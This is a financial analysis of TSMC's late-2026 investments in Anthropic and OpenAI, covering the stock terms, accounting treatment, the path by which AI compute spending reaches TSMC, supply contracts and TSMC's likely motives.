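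Whether OpenAI's investors have a ratchet is not public. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI now plans its IPO for the first half of 2027, so without a ratchet, TSMC's protection may not last long. If TSMC bought in December and OpenAI listed in June, the preference would last about six months.

### How the two investments compare

The Anthropic shares have a public price every trading day, while anyone valuing OpenAI preferred stock has to estimate.

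| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Completed on 20 November | Approved, with no public report of completion |
| Stock | Class N common | Preferred |
| Price paid | $83 a share | Not public |
| Source of current value | Nasdaq share price | Estimate |
| How TSMC could sell | On Nasdaq from about 20 May 2027 | To a private buyer, until OpenAI lists |
| Protection in a low-priced sale | None | Probably a liquidation preference |

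Private companies often require stockholders to get permission before selling, or reserve the right to buy the shares first. A buyer would also know less about OpenAI than about a listed company, and would probably want a lower price. TSMC might not be able to sell immediately after an IPO either, because existing stockholders commonly agree to a lock-up of about 180 days. If OpenAI listed in June 2027 on those terms, TSMC could not sell on the exchange until around December, about seven months after it could sell its Anthropic shares.

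OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation is a headline figure, which for a private company is usually the price of its newest preferred shares multiplied by all its shares, including common stock with no liquidation preference. Common stock is normally worth somewhat less than preferred, so this method tends to overstate the value of the whole company. Anthropic's market value comes from trading in common stock, so comparing the two figures directly slightly favors OpenAI.

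### How TSMC would account for them

TSMC follows the version of International Financial Reporting Standards used in Taiwan. A small stake that gives TSMC no significant influence goes on its balance sheet at fair value, roughly what it could sell the stake for on that date. TSMC must update this value every quarter. The approval to buy OpenAI stock is not an asset, so TSMC records nothing for OpenAI on its balance sheet unless it buys the stock.

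To value its Anthropic stake, TSMC starts with the share price on the last day of the quarter. It may apply a discount for the legal limits on reselling the shares, because a buyer today would face them too. The stake will first appear on the 31 December balance sheet.

By default, a company records changes in an equity investment's value in profit or loss, where they affect the quarter's reported profit. If it does not hold the investment for trading, it can instead record them in "other comprehensive income", a category outside net profit. It must choose when it buys the stock and cannot change its mind later. TSMC has generally chosen other comprehensive income for its strategic shareholdings, so it will probably do the same with Anthropic. The $229 million gain as of 3 December would then raise TSMC's equity without raising its net profit, and a later sale would not move the gain into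 profit.

The OpenAI stake would be harder to value. TSMC would probably start from the price it paid, then adjust for later funding rounds, OpenAI's results and the share prices of similar companies, especially Anthropic. It would also have to judge how likely a sale or an IPO was, because the liquidation preference matters only in some outcomes. If OpenAI's value fell to $1 trillion, the stake would be worth between $400 million and $500 million. It would be worth close to $400 million if an ordinary IPO without a ratchet were weeks away.

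TSMC may not have the same accounting choice for OpenAI. The option to keep changes in value out of profit covers only stock that counts as equity for its issuer. Some preferred stock counts as debt under these standards, for example when investors can demand their money back on a certain date. If OpenAI's stock had a term like that, TSMC would have to report every change in its value in profit or loss. The effect would be small because a $100 million loss would be about 0.4% of TSMC's third-quarter net profit.

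## How the AI companies' spending reaches TSMC's factories

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing, so a cloud company and a chip designer usually take a share of the money before any reaches TSMC. Of every $100 an AI company spends renting Nvidia accelerators, roughly $4 probably reaches TSMC. But Anthropic alone had signed $895.4 billion of computing and infrastructure commitments by early November, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). TSMC also makes nearly all the accelerators that the two companies use, whichever designer sells them.

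### The path of a payment

If Anthropic rents Nvidia accelerators from Microsoft, Microsoft spends part of the rent on electricity, staff and buildings, and keeps some as profit. The rest gradually repays what Microsoft spent on servers. Most of the price of an AI server goes to Nvidia for the accelerators. Nvidia keeps about three quarters of its revenue as gross profit, the amount left after production costs. It spends the rest on memory, circuit boards, assembly, and the wafers and advanced packaging it buys from TSMC.

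The payments happen in roughly the opposite order. Nvidia orders wafers months before it has chips to sell, Microsoft buys servers before it can rent them out, and Anthropic pays the rent over several years. By the time an AI company has trouble paying for the servers it rents, TSMC has usually already received its money for the chips in them. The danger to TSMC is that chip designers will order fewer chips afterwards.

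Sometimes an equipment lessor takes the cloud company's place. Forkast describes a company set up to buy Google's accelerators and lease them to Anthropic. Investors lend that company the money, relying on Broadcom's credit rather than Anthropic's. Anthropic still needs a data centre to house the chips, but it pays for them separately from the building and the power.

### Which chips TSMC makes

Anthropic uses accelerators from four designers: Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. It says in its prospectus that it manages them "as a single, fungible pool" (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*). If one supplier is late or expensive, Anthropic can move some work to another's chips.

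Nvidia sells mostly to cloud companies and other data-centre operators, so Anthropic usually pays it indirectly. Rijo counts up to about $206 billion in Anthropic capacity deals that run on Nvidia chips. TSMC manufactures Nvidia's current accelerators, and Ramaswamy points out in *TSMC Is Critical for AI, and Its Shares Are on Sale* that Nvidia depends on TSMC for them.

In July 2026 AMD agreed to supply Anthropic with MI450 accelerators in Helios racks, complete cabinets of connected servers. The agreement covers up to two gigawatts, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists About $2.5 Billion AMD Stock Purchase* (2026), and AMD expects to start installing the first gigawatt in the first half of 2027. A gigawatt here measures the electricity that the equipment can draw, which is how the industry usually states the size of large data centres. AMD has said that the MI450's main computing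 chips use TSMC's 2-nanometre process, its most advanced. (The nanometre figure is a name for a generation of manufacturing technology and no longer measures any one part of the chip.)

Google designs the overall chip for its accelerators, called TPUs. Broadcom turns much of that design into a layout that a foundry can manufacture, then buys the production from TSMC. CRN's *Broadcom Signs Anthropic, Google TPU ‘Groundbreaking’ Deals To Drive AI Capacity* reports that Broadcom has a long-term agreement to develop and supply future generations of TPUs. In April, Anthropic (2026) announced a deal with Google and Broadcom for multiple gigawatts of TPU capacity from 2027. StorageNewsletter (2026) put the amount at 5 gigawatts, with up to another 5 from Amazon.

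Amazon's Trainium3 accelerator uses a 3-nanometre process, but Amazon did not name the manufacturer when it introduced the chip. Fortune (2025) listed TSMC, Marvell and Intel among the companies that had previously worked on Amazon's data-centre chips. TSMC is by far the most likely manufacturer, because it makes most of the world's 3-nanometre chips and Marvell designs chips but owns no advanced foundry.

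Having several chip suppliers therefore gives Anthropic little protection against a problem at TSMC. An earthquake or a blockade that stopped production in Taiwan would cut the supply of Nvidia, AMD, Google and almost certainly Amazon chips at the same time. TSMC has a factory complex in Arizona, but most of its advanced capacity is still in Taiwan.

*Anthropic遞交IPO上市申請 文件指晶片集中台灣具重大風險* (翁, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that chip production is concentrated in Taiwan, where natural disasters and geopolitical conflict could interrupt it. The company also warned of shortages of the fast memory that accelerators need. According to Cape Fear Advisors, the final prospectus names TSMC as the foundry behind the Taiwan risk.

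### What Anthropic has agreed to pay

Anthropic's largest disclosed supply contracts are below. The Broadcom and Microsoft figures come from the final prospectus of 19 November, as Cape Fear Advisors reported them. The others come from *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Sean, Zinner, 2026) and EconoTimes.

| Supplier | Commitment | Period | Main accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $125.2 billion in rent | Five years | Google TPUs |
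| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Google TPUs |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Nvidia |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Amazon Trainium |
| Microsoft | At least $47.2 billion | To June 2033 | Nvidia |
| AMD | Up to 2 gigawatts | From the first half of 2027 | AMD MI450 |

Some of these amounts are firmer than others. Anthropic must pay the Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimums even if it uses less capacity, and it can leave those contracts only if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. The SpaceXAI figure is a maximum. Payments should reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI has delivered everything, which Anthropic expected to happen in December 2026. But after initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either company can cancel on 90 days' notice. Adding up the column would therefore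 overstate what Anthropic is certain to owe, as Zinner warns.

Some of the figures changed during the few weeks of the IPO. Google's minimum rose from $114.5 billion in the October filing to $121.3 billion a week later, and Microsoft's rose from $44.9 billion to $47.2 billion. Rijo found $161.2 billion of Broadcom equipment leases in the October filing, $36 billion more than the rent in the final prospectus. The two numbers may cover different sets of leases. The lower one is safer to use because it is more recent and refers to a single named arrangement.

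Under the Broadcom lease, an Anthropic subsidiary owes a quarterly fee for the equipment. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes instead of cash, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic blacked out the price of each "pod", a large group of connected chips, in the public copy of the contracts, so outsiders cannot work out how many chips the $125.2 billion will pay for or how many wafers TSMC will sell as a result.

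Anthropic also expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion for further TPU capacity that suppliers will deliver between 2028 and 2031. It leaves this estimate out of its table of obligations because the amount depends on how much capacity is delivered and on what terms. TSMC has to decide now how many factories to build for those years, so the estimate may be as useful to it as a firm contract for 2026.

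The contracts matter far more to Broadcom than to the cloud companies. According to *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), Anthropic's average yearly commitment to Broadcom equals about 39% of Broadcom's total revenue. The equivalent figure is only 4.1% for Alphabet (Google's parent company), 2.1% for Microsoft and 1.5% for Amazon. If Anthropic cut back, Google or Amazon could probably find other uses for much of the capacity. Broadcom would have a harder time replacing the business, and its orders go straight to TSMC.

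Anthropic is due to pay $69.8 billion of its commitments in the 12 months after 30 September. In the third quarter it spent $9.86 billion on computing and infrastructure, or 58 cents for each dollar of revenue. This spending should rise quickly as suppliers deliver more capacity, but late deliveries can delay the increase. Microsoft told investors in October that some of the accelerator capacity it rents from other companies was behind schedule, as Sean reported. Anthropic can cancel any capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver.

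### What OpenAI has agreed to pay

OpenAI has not published a prospectus, so its commitments are known mainly from announcements and press reports. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put the total at $750 billion in September, up from the figure of more than $665 billion that The Information had reported in July. The largest agreements with public terms are:

- Oracle: about $300 billion of computing over roughly five years, as newspapers reported in September 2025
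- Microsoft: $250 billion of cloud services, announced in October 2025
- Amazon: $38 billion of cloud services, announced in November 2025, and a further $100 billion over eight years, announced in February 2026
- Broadcom: 10 gigawatts of accelerators that OpenAI designs, due by the end of 2029
- AMD: 6 gigawatts of accelerators, with the first gigawatt due in the second half of 2026
- Cerebras: 750 megawatts of computing through 2028, announced in January 2026

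The three cloud agreements were worth $688 billion when the companies announced them. OpenAI has already spent some of that, and the companies may have changed the terms without announcing it. The gigawatt figures are an even less certain guide to spending because they describe planned equipment, much of which OpenAI still has to finance.

Oracle and Microsoft supply OpenAI mostly with Nvidia accelerators, and the expanded Amazon agreement includes Trainium. Tom's Hardware describes both OpenAI and Anthropic as heavy users of Nvidia chips through cloud companies. Cerebras makes each accelerator from most of a wafer instead of cutting the wafer into many chips. According to Cerebras's prospectus, the third generation covers 46,225 square millimetres, about 29 times the silicon area in Nvidia's B200, and uses TSMC's 5-nanometre process. So spending under OpenAI's agreements reaches TSMC about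 as reliably as spending under Anthropic's.

### The shorter route through custom chips

An AI company can shorten the chain between itself and TSMC by ordering a custom chip. It usually still pays a partner such as Broadcom, but it no longer pays Nvidia's gross margin. If it also owns or leases the equipment, it avoids the cloud company's profit on the chips. But it takes on the design cost and the risk that the chip is late or disappointing. A chip designed for one company's models may also be hard to resell if those models change.

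OpenAI's chip, Jalapeño, takes this route. OpenAI developed it with Broadcom, and TSMC makes the first version on its 3-nanometre process, an unnamed industry analyst told Business Today, according to Newtalk新聞. The analyst argued that this makes OpenAI something like a direct customer of TSMC, which overstates the relationship a little if Broadcom places the orders, as it does for Google. But OpenAI now has a say in the design and the choice of manufacturing process, and TSMC can learn about OpenAI's plans years before the chips reach a data centre.

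Anthropic's plans are at an earlier stage and may involve a foundry other than TSMC. In April, Reuters reported that Anthropic was considering developing its own chips in response to shortages, according to TechNews' *Anthropic 自研晶片有譜？* (2026). In early July, The Information reported that Anthropic was in talks with Samsung, whose foundry business competes with TSMC. Constantin's *Anthropic is in talks with Samsung to manufacture a custom AI chip* (2026) reports that the project was still in its early stages and Anthropic had not committed to a design.

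The reports became more definite within weeks. On 14 July, *Samsung Reportedly Lands Anthropic as Foundry Customer* (Zafar, 2026) relayed a report that Samsung had won a contract to make the chip on its 2-nanometre process. The sources expected the order to help Samsung's foundry business grow again and recover from its losses. In August, *Anthropic co-designing custom AI inference chips to bypass costly Nvidia GPUs* (Martindale, 2026) described a chip for inference (running finished models rather than training new ones) and also named Samsung as the reported manufacturer.

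TSMC may still get some of the work. Also in August, iTiger mentioned media reports that Anthropic had begun talks with TSMC about advanced manufacturing and packaging. This is weaker evidence than the reports about Samsung because iTiger did not identify the original reports. Both sets of reports could be true, since chip companies often talk to two foundries to get a better price, and some hire both. Anthropic had not published the chip's architecture or production schedule.

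Samsung had already become an Anthropic shareholder in the spring funding round, along with the memory makers Micron and SK Hynix, according to StorageNewsletter. Samsung sells memory as well as foundry services, so the investment alone does not show that it was pursuing the chip order.

An Anthropic chip made by Samsung would not quickly take much business from TSMC. A new advanced accelerator commonly takes two years or more to go from early design to volume production, so this one, which had no settled design in July 2026, would probably reach it in 2028. Until then, TSMC will make nearly all the accelerators under Anthropic's existing contracts. The greater danger for TSMC is that a successful chip would show other designers that Samsung can make a leading accelerator.

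### How much of a dollar TSMC receives

No company publishes TSMC's share of data-centre spending, but three quantities give a rough estimate:

TSMC's share = accelerator share × (1 − designer's gross margin) × part of the designer's costs paid to TSMC

The accelerator share is the portion of a data centre's cost that goes to the chip designer. Nvidia told analysts in August 2025 that a one-gigawatt AI data centre cost about $50 billion to $60 billion, including about $35 billion for Nvidia's own products, or 58% to 70% of the total. The figure is more than a year old and includes some of Nvidia's networking equipment as well as accelerators.

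Nvidia's gross margin was about 75% in the quarter that ended in January 2026, so its production costs were about 25 cents for each dollar of sales. AMD's was around 55%. Broadcom does not publish a margin for custom accelerators, but it has told investors that they have lower margins than its other products.

TSMC's share of the production cost is the least certain input. Epoch AI, a research group, has estimated that Nvidia's B200 chip costs about $6,400 to make and that memory accounts for nearly half of this. TSMC therefore gets at most a little over half of the chip's cost. Its share is smaller when Nvidia sells a complete rack, because the cost then includes boards, cables and cooling. A range of 30% to 50% seems reasonable.

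The custom-chip row in the table assumes that the chip costs as much to make as the Nvidia one, that its designer earns a 50% margin, and that the rest of the data centre costs the same.

| Case | Accelerator share | Designer's gross margin | Part of costs paid to TSMC | TSMC's share of a dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, low | 58% | 75% | 30% | 4.4 cents |
| Nvidia, middle | 65% | 75% | 40% | 6.5 cents |
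| Nvidia, high | 70% | 75% | 50% | 8.8 cents |
| Custom chip, middle | 48% | 50% | 40% | 9.6 cents |

With the low and high assumptions, the custom-chip result ranges from about 6 to 13 cents. TSMC gets a larger share of each dollar because the data centre costs less, but it earns no more from each chip. If a data centre costs $100 million with Nvidia accelerators, TSMC receives $6.5 million. With the custom chip, the same data centre costs $67.5 million and TSMC still receives $6.5 million. TSMC gains only if the AI company spends the savings on more chips, which OpenAI and Anthropic probably would while they are short of computing capacity.

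TSMC's own figures provide a check on the Nvidia estimate. TSMC said that AI accelerators brought in a high-teens percentage of its 2025 revenue of about $122 billion, which implies $21 billion to $23 billion. Over roughly the same period, Nvidia sold about $194 billion of data-centre products and Broadcom about $20 billion of AI products. TSMC therefore received about 10 or 11 cents for each dollar of the designers' sales. Multiplying by the 65% accelerator share gives about 7 cents per dollar of data-centre spending, close to the middle case. The data are not precise enough to justify such a close match, since the companies' financial years differ and TSMC leaves networking chips out of its accelerator figure.

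These estimates are based on the cost of building a data centre, but the rent an AI company pays also covers electricity, staff and the cloud company's profit. If 60% of the rent repays the cost of building and equipping the data centre, TSMC's share falls from 6.5 to 3.9 cents of each dollar the AI company pays. The 60% is an assumption, and the real figure varies a lot between contracts.

At that rate, the $69.8 billion that Anthropic owes within a year corresponds to about $2.7 billion for TSMC. The effect on TSMC's sales is probably larger because suppliers are buying chips now for capacity that Anthropic will pay for later. Analysts at the bank Mizuho estimated in the spring that Broadcom would take in $21 billion from Anthropic in 2026 and $42 billion in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware. If Broadcom has a 50% margin and 40% of its costs go to TSMC, it would pay TSMC about $4.2 billion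 for this work in 2026 and $8.4 billion in 2027. The 2026 amount is roughly 2.5% of TSMC's likely revenue for the year, and it covers only one of the routes by which Anthropic's spending reaches TSMC.

### AI's share of TSMC's revenue, and the limits on capacity

TSMC's high-teens figure for 2025 covers only AI accelerators and the controller chips in their memory, not the ordinary processors and networking chips that AI data centres also need. High-performance computing, a much broader category that also includes chips for personal computers, made up 58% of TSMC's revenue that year. AI's full share of revenue was somewhere between the two figures.

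Accelerators' share of TSMC's revenue has probably risen in 2026. If the fourth quarter matches the third, TSMC's revenue for the year will be about 42% higher than in 2025. Accelerators would make up about 27% of the 2026 total if they brought in half of the increase, and about 35% if they brought in three quarters. In January, TSMC forecast that its accelerator revenue would grow by an average of 55% to 60% a year from 2024 to 2029.

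TSMC could have sold more AI chips if it had been able to make them. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts in January that capacity was very tight. He had asked cloud companies whether a lack of electricity would hold back their data centres, and they replied that TSMC's chip supply was the bottleneck.

Wei also said that a new factory takes two to three years to build, so TSMC's 2026 spending will add almost nothing to output that year and only a little in 2027. Most of the benefit will come in 2028 and 2029. TSMC can get somewhat more output from existing factories by improving their productivity and converting older production lines, but in the meantime the chip designers that serve OpenAI and Anthropic have to compete for capacity with one another, Apple and TSMC's other customers.

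## Why TSMC invested

TSMC says the two stakes will help the AI industry grow, and that TSMC will grow with it. Analysts have suggested narrower aims, such as keeping Anthropic and OpenAI funded, learning about future demand for chips, or making money. A stake of about 0.04% is too small to do much for any of these aims, so TSMC more likely wanted good relations with two companies that increasingly influence which chips get made and who makes them.

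### TSMC's own account

Kevin Zhang, TSMC's deputy co-chief operating officer, gave an interview to Nikkei Asia in mid-November. Parekh quotes him as describing the investments as part of a "reinforcing loop to basically build a richer and healthier and hopefully a bigger ecosystem". Zhang runs business development and global sales. He is also the executive customers approach when they want more production capacity, according to 自由時報's *不是魏哲家！台積電產能搶翻天 大家竟都在找「這位高層」喬產線* (2026).

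Presumably, AI companies with more money rent more computing, so cloud companies buy more accelerators and chip designers order more wafers. TSMC would then earn more and build more factories, making computing more plentiful and allowing the AI companies to sell more of their own products. DIGITIMES's *張曉強：台積設5億美元基金挖掘下一個晶片大廠 押注AI基建正循環* (2026) describes Zhang as betting on the same idea, a "positive cycle" in AI infrastructure.

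TSMC's own money adds little to this loop. If Anthropic spent the whole $500 million renting Nvidia accelerators, about $20 million would reach TSMC. Zhang may have meant more generally that TSMC does better when the companies at the end of the chain are healthy.

TSMC also had more demand for its AI chips than it could meet, Zhang told a Nikkei business forum on 11 November, according to DIGITIMES's *張曉強：AI算力成最關鍵商品 台積電AI晶片供不應求* (2026). So if the stakes are meant to support demand, it must be demand in 2028 and 2029, when most of the factories TSMC is paying for now will be running. TSMC has to commit that money before it knows whether AI companies will still be able to afford so much computing.

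### The new investment company

The investment company the board approved at the same meeting has a clearer purpose. It can invest up to $500 million in TSMC's suppliers and in start-ups that might become the next Nvidia or Broadcom. Zhang told Nikkei that Nvidia was once a start-up too. He said it was time to "formalize" TSMC's investing, and did not rule out adding more money later.

王 (2026) reported in *押寶AI雙雄！台積電擬砸最高10億美元入股OpenAI、Anthropic，歷年創投布局一次看* that, as of the day of the board meeting, TSMC had not disclosed the new company's name, managers or targets. It also had not said whether the company would be involved in the two AI stakes. An existing subsidiary, TSMC Partners, bought the Anthropic shares, so that purchase did not need the new company.

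Some accounts count the investment company twice. AiSeek's *TSMC plans $500 million fund, extending investments to upstream partners* (2026) lists a new $500 million fund for start-ups and a separate $500 million investment firm, which are almost certainly the same thing. Both AiSeek and Parekh give a total of $1.7 billion, and subtracting the two AI stakes and a $200 million start-up fund from 2021 leaves only enough for one of them.

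Parekh also reports that TSMC has never invested in its suppliers before. That may be true of its start-up funds, but TSMC itself has bought stakes in two makers of chipmaking equipment, ASML and IMS Nanofabrication.

### What TSMC invested in before

TSMC has invested in start-ups since 1996, when a subsidiary contributed $20 million to an externally managed venture fund. In 2000 its board approved up to $50 million more, mainly for young companies that had important design skills and might become customers. VentureTech Alliance, a firm founded in 2001, has managed several later funds, financed almost entirely by TSMC. Three of those funds closed in the first half of 2025. TSMC still owned 99.9% of another, the Emerging Fund, at the end of June 2026. This is the 2021 fund of about $200 million whose returns Zhang called "exceptional".

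VentureTech Alliance has backed Ayar Labs and Celestial AI, which use light to carry data between chips, and Etched and Positron, which build hardware for running trained AI models. 王 warns against treating every company in VentureTech's portfolio as a TSMC holding, because investing in a fund is different from buying a company's shares directly.

Wu Chin-jung, a semiconductor industry veteran, told Business Today that TSMC used its venture investments to find promising customers early, according to Newtalk新聞. Wu cited Monolithic Power Systems (MPS), which makes power chips for AI servers. A TSMC venture fund took a stake in MPS in 2008, and MPS had revenue of $1.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 63% from a year earlier. But MPS had been publicly traded since 2004, so it is a weak example of finding a company early.

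TSMC has also bought stakes directly. The main ones before 2026 were:

| Year | Company | Connection to TSMC | Amount | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Motech | None in chips (it made solar cells) | About NT$6.2 billion for 20% | TSMC closed its own solar subsidiary in 2015 |
| 2012 | ASML | Sells TSMC the machines that project patterns onto wafers | About €838 million for 5% | Sold by the end of 2015 |
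| 2023 | IMS Nanofabrication | Makes machines that write patterns onto masks | Up to $432.8 million for 10% | No sale reported |
| 2023 | Arm | Licenses processor designs to TSMC's customers | Nearly $100 million | Sold by April 2026 |

The ASML stake cost about $1 billion at the exchange rate of the time, the same as the combined limit on TSMC's investments in Anthropic and OpenAI. But TSMC was much smaller then, and the purchase equalled nearly a fifth of its 2012 profit. The ASML investment also had a specific purpose. ASML was developing extreme ultraviolet lithography, which could print the finer patterns TSMC needed for its future chips, and TSMC also agreed to fund some of the research.

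Arm is the closer precedent. In September 2023, two days before Arm's shares started trading, TSMC (2023) announced that its board had approved buying up to $100 million of them at the IPO price. The board approved the IMS purchase at the same meeting. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, had explained the interest in Arm by saying, "We want it to be successful, we want it to be healthy" (*TSMC to buy a 10% equity interest in IMS Nanofabrication Global*). Zhang gave much the same reason for investing in Anthropic and OpenAI three years later.

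Arm priced its IPO at $51, so TSMC received just under 2 million shares. It sold them all within 31 months. Arm traded above $100 for most of 2024 and 2025, so TSMC probably at least doubled its money. TSMC wanted Arm to be healthy but apparently did not feel it had to remain a shareholder, and it may treat Anthropic the same way.

Anthropic and OpenAI are less directly connected to TSMC's chip production than any of these companies except Motech. ASML and IMS make equipment for chip production. A start-up like Ayar Labs may order chips, and Arm's designs go into chips that TSMC's customers order. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent computers from cloud companies, and those computers use other companies' accelerators. OpenAI is a partial exception because TSMC makes its custom chip. Analysts cited in 三立新聞網's *台積電入手OpenAI特別股 利空還是利多？* call the two investments TSMC's first direct stakes in companies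 that create the demand for computing.

### Keeping the AI companies funded

Shih Li-kang, a research manager at Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute, thinks TSMC, Nvidia and the cloud companies all need Anthropic and OpenAI to succeed. Shih told Business Today that the two must raise enough money to operate for at least two years. By then they would have finished building their data centres and paid what they owe for computing, and could start making steady profits.

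This is a good reason for someone to fund the AI companies, but TSMC's contribution is small relative to their spending. Anthropic spent $9.86 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, so $500 million covers less than five days at that rate. It covers less than three days of the $69.8 billion that Anthropic owes over the 12 months from the end of September. $500 million would offset about three and a half days of OpenAI's third-quarter operating loss.

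Shih's argument is stronger when applied to the suppliers as a group. The seven buyers in the placement invested $26 billion, equal to about four and a half months of Anthropic's commitments, although nearly half of it replaced money that Google and AMD had already agreed to provide. TSMC could have left the investing to the others, and Anthropic would have had 0.4% less money.

The timing also fits Anthropic poorly. Its IPO and the placement brought in about $117 billion after costs, or 1.7 times the first year's commitments, not counting customer revenue. Anthropic could probably have met Shih's two-year test without TSMC. OpenAI needs the help more, since investors have been reluctant to complete its autumn round, but TSMC has announced no purchase from it.

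TSMC's endorsement could be worth more to OpenAI and Anthropic than its money. Few investors know as much about future chip orders, so a purchase by TSMC might persuade others that demand for AI is real. There is little evidence of this so far. Anthropic's IPO sold above its price range, but Google and Nvidia were each investing 20 times as much as TSMC, and their backing presumably mattered more. OpenAI was still looking for buyers nearly four weeks after TSMC's board approved the purchase.

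### Finding out what the AI companies will need

Wu suggested a different benefit, that owning shares would give TSMC a clearer view of the end market. The analysts cited by 三立新聞網 believe TSMC wants to follow changes in how AI models are trained and run, what kinds of computing the AI companies need, and how data centres are developing. It can use this information to plan its capacity for advanced chips and packaging.

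Better information would be valuable because TSMC decides how much to build two or three years before the chips come out. If a better forecast saved just 1% of November's capital budget, the savings would be about $409 million, which is most of the price of one stake.

The shares may not provide the information. As an ordinary shareholder in Anthropic, TSMC can read the same financial reports as everyone else, and securities law limits what Anthropic can tell it privately. Anthropic's public prospectus already lists its computing contracts in detail. OpenAI, as a private company, might agree to give TSMC regular information along with the preferred stock, but investors who own 0.04% of a company rarely get much.

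TSMC also has better sources. Chip designers give it forecasts and place orders long before a data centre opens, and C.C. Wei, its chief executive, has asked cloud companies directly about their plans. Both AI companies are short of computing power, so their executives would surely talk to TSMC even if it owned no shares. The investment might make those conversations friendlier or more frequent, which would be useful but hard to measure.

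### Getting closer to future chip customers

Parekh points out that both AI companies are designing their own chips. OpenAI already uses TSMC through Broadcom, but Anthropic has reportedly chosen Samsung to make its first chip. Samsung bought Anthropic stock in the spring, and reports of the chip order followed in July. TSMC may have noticed that Samsung, a competing foundry, was becoming both a shareholder in Anthropic and its supplier.

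TSMC has little need to invest in companies to win their chip orders, although the dates suggest a connection. It already has more customers than it can serve. A foundry order for an advanced accelerator depends on performance, price, delivery dates and how many working chips come from each wafer, and a 0.045% stake would not make up for a worse offer.

TSMC also set the same investment ceiling for both companies, an odd choice if it was trying to win a particular order. It already makes OpenAI's chip and could have offered Anthropic more. Instead, it joined a placement in which six other companies bought the same class of Anthropic stock at the same price.

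TSMC more likely invested to build general goodwill with AI companies before they place larger orders. These companies used to take whatever accelerators cloud companies offered, but they now help to design chips and choose where to have them made. Goodwill would not have required any promise in return, and none is public. At least five of the other six placement buyers also rely on TSMC to make chips, so its absence would have been noticeable.

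The explanation could depend heavily on who proposed the deals, which is not public. Anthropic and OpenAI have strong reasons to want the maker of nearly all their accelerators as a shareholder. If they asked TSMC to invest, TSMC may have agreed simply because that was easier than refusing.

### Making money

*TSMC investiert* (2026), a German market report, says TSMC wants to earn more from the AI boom and broaden its business. The first motive is plausible, since most companies hope their investments will rise in value. As of 3 December, TSMC had an unrealized gain of $229 million on its Anthropic investment.

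But even very good returns would matter little to a company of TSMC's size. If both stakes doubled, the gain of $1 billion would be a little over 1% of TSMC's likely profit for 2026. If both rose tenfold, TSMC would gain $9 billion, about a tenth of one year's profit. For that to happen, Anthropic would have to be worth about $11 trillion and OpenAI $12.5 trillion.

The stakes also do little to diversify TSMC's business. A slump that made chip designers cut their orders would probably lower the value of Anthropic and OpenAI too, so TSMC would lose money on its shares while its factories had less work.

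TSMC's record suggests that financial returns are a secondary reason for its investments. It sold its ASML shares in 2015 and missed most of their later rise, which makes sense if it had bought them mainly to get better machines. The money it put into OpenAI and Anthropic had no obviously better use inside the company. Another $1 billion would not speed up factory building much, because construction time is the limit, and TSMC was already raising its dividend by more than that each quarter.

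### Whether TSMC was replacing Nvidia

Parekh suggested on 16 November that TSMC was filling a gap left by Nvidia. Jensen Huang, who co-founded Nvidia and ran it for more than 30 years, had resigned the previous week. Under Huang, Nvidia had invested heavily in companies that used its chips and guaranteed some of their obligations. Parekh called this support the "Jensen put", after the put option, a financial contract that guarantees its owner a minimum selling price, and argued that it had been paused.

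TSMC must have been negotiating while Huang still ran Nvidia, so his departure probably did not lead it to invest. He left in the same week that TSMC's board met, but the board meets about once a quarter. Anthropic named TSMC as a buyer in the placement in a filing on the day of the meeting, and seven large companies do not usually agree on the terms of a $26 billion share sale in a few days.

Nvidia left no shortfall in this deal either. The same filing listed Nvidia for $10 billion of Anthropic stock, and the company completed the purchase on 20 November, after Huang had left.

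TSMC's investments are also far too small to replace what Nvidia had been doing. Parekh credits Nvidia with $530 billion of guarantees, more than 120 investments and $140 billion of deals in two months. TSMC's $1.7 billion is about 0.3% of the guarantees alone. Parekh acknowledges that the move is small, but considers it more important as a sign that a cautious company is changing direction.

A weaker version of the claim could still be right. If Nvidia's next chief executive cuts back on financing customers, AI companies will look for other suppliers with plenty of cash, such as TSMC. A larger TSMC investment in 2027, while Nvidia was cutting back, would be much better evidence than the two 2026 purchases, which TSMC planned before Huang resigned.

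### Why TSMC chose both companies

Anthropic and OpenAI compete for the same customers, but both run their models almost entirely on chips from TSMC, so TSMC gets paid whichever one a customer chooses. The analysts cited by 三立新聞網 say TSMC also gets work from both standard and custom accelerators, as long as they use its advanced processes.

TSMC also gains from having both OpenAI and Anthropic as strong rivals to each other. Each has to keep buying computing power to match the other's models, while a single winner might feel less pressure to spend. Shih thinks TSMC would benefit most if both companies held off Chinese competitors, with Anthropic leading among businesses and OpenAI among individual users. American cloud companies would then keep their advantage, and their chip suppliers would keep ordering wafers from TSMC.

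A stake in only one of the two companies could have damaged customers' trust in TSMC. Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI all depend on TSMC's scarce capacity, as 自由時報 reported in October. If TSMC had backed Anthropic alone, OpenAI and its chip suppliers might have wondered whether TSMC would prioritize chips meant for Anthropic. Even without proof, that suspicion could have encouraged them to try Samsung or Intel. TSMC's business depends on competing chip designers trusting it with their plans, and that trust is worth more to it than a $500 million shareholding.

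TSMC has supported competing companies before. Etched and Positron, two start-ups in VentureTech Alliance's portfolio, compete with Nvidia, one of TSMC's largest customers. Nvidia has kept ordering from TSMC, perhaps because no other foundry is as good.

TSMC does not treat every AI developer equally. Google and Meta also run their models on TSMC chips, and Google competes directly with Anthropic and OpenAI. But Google and Meta make large profits from advertising and do not need a chip supplier's money. TSMC has so far treated OpenAI and Anthropic equally only in its approvals.

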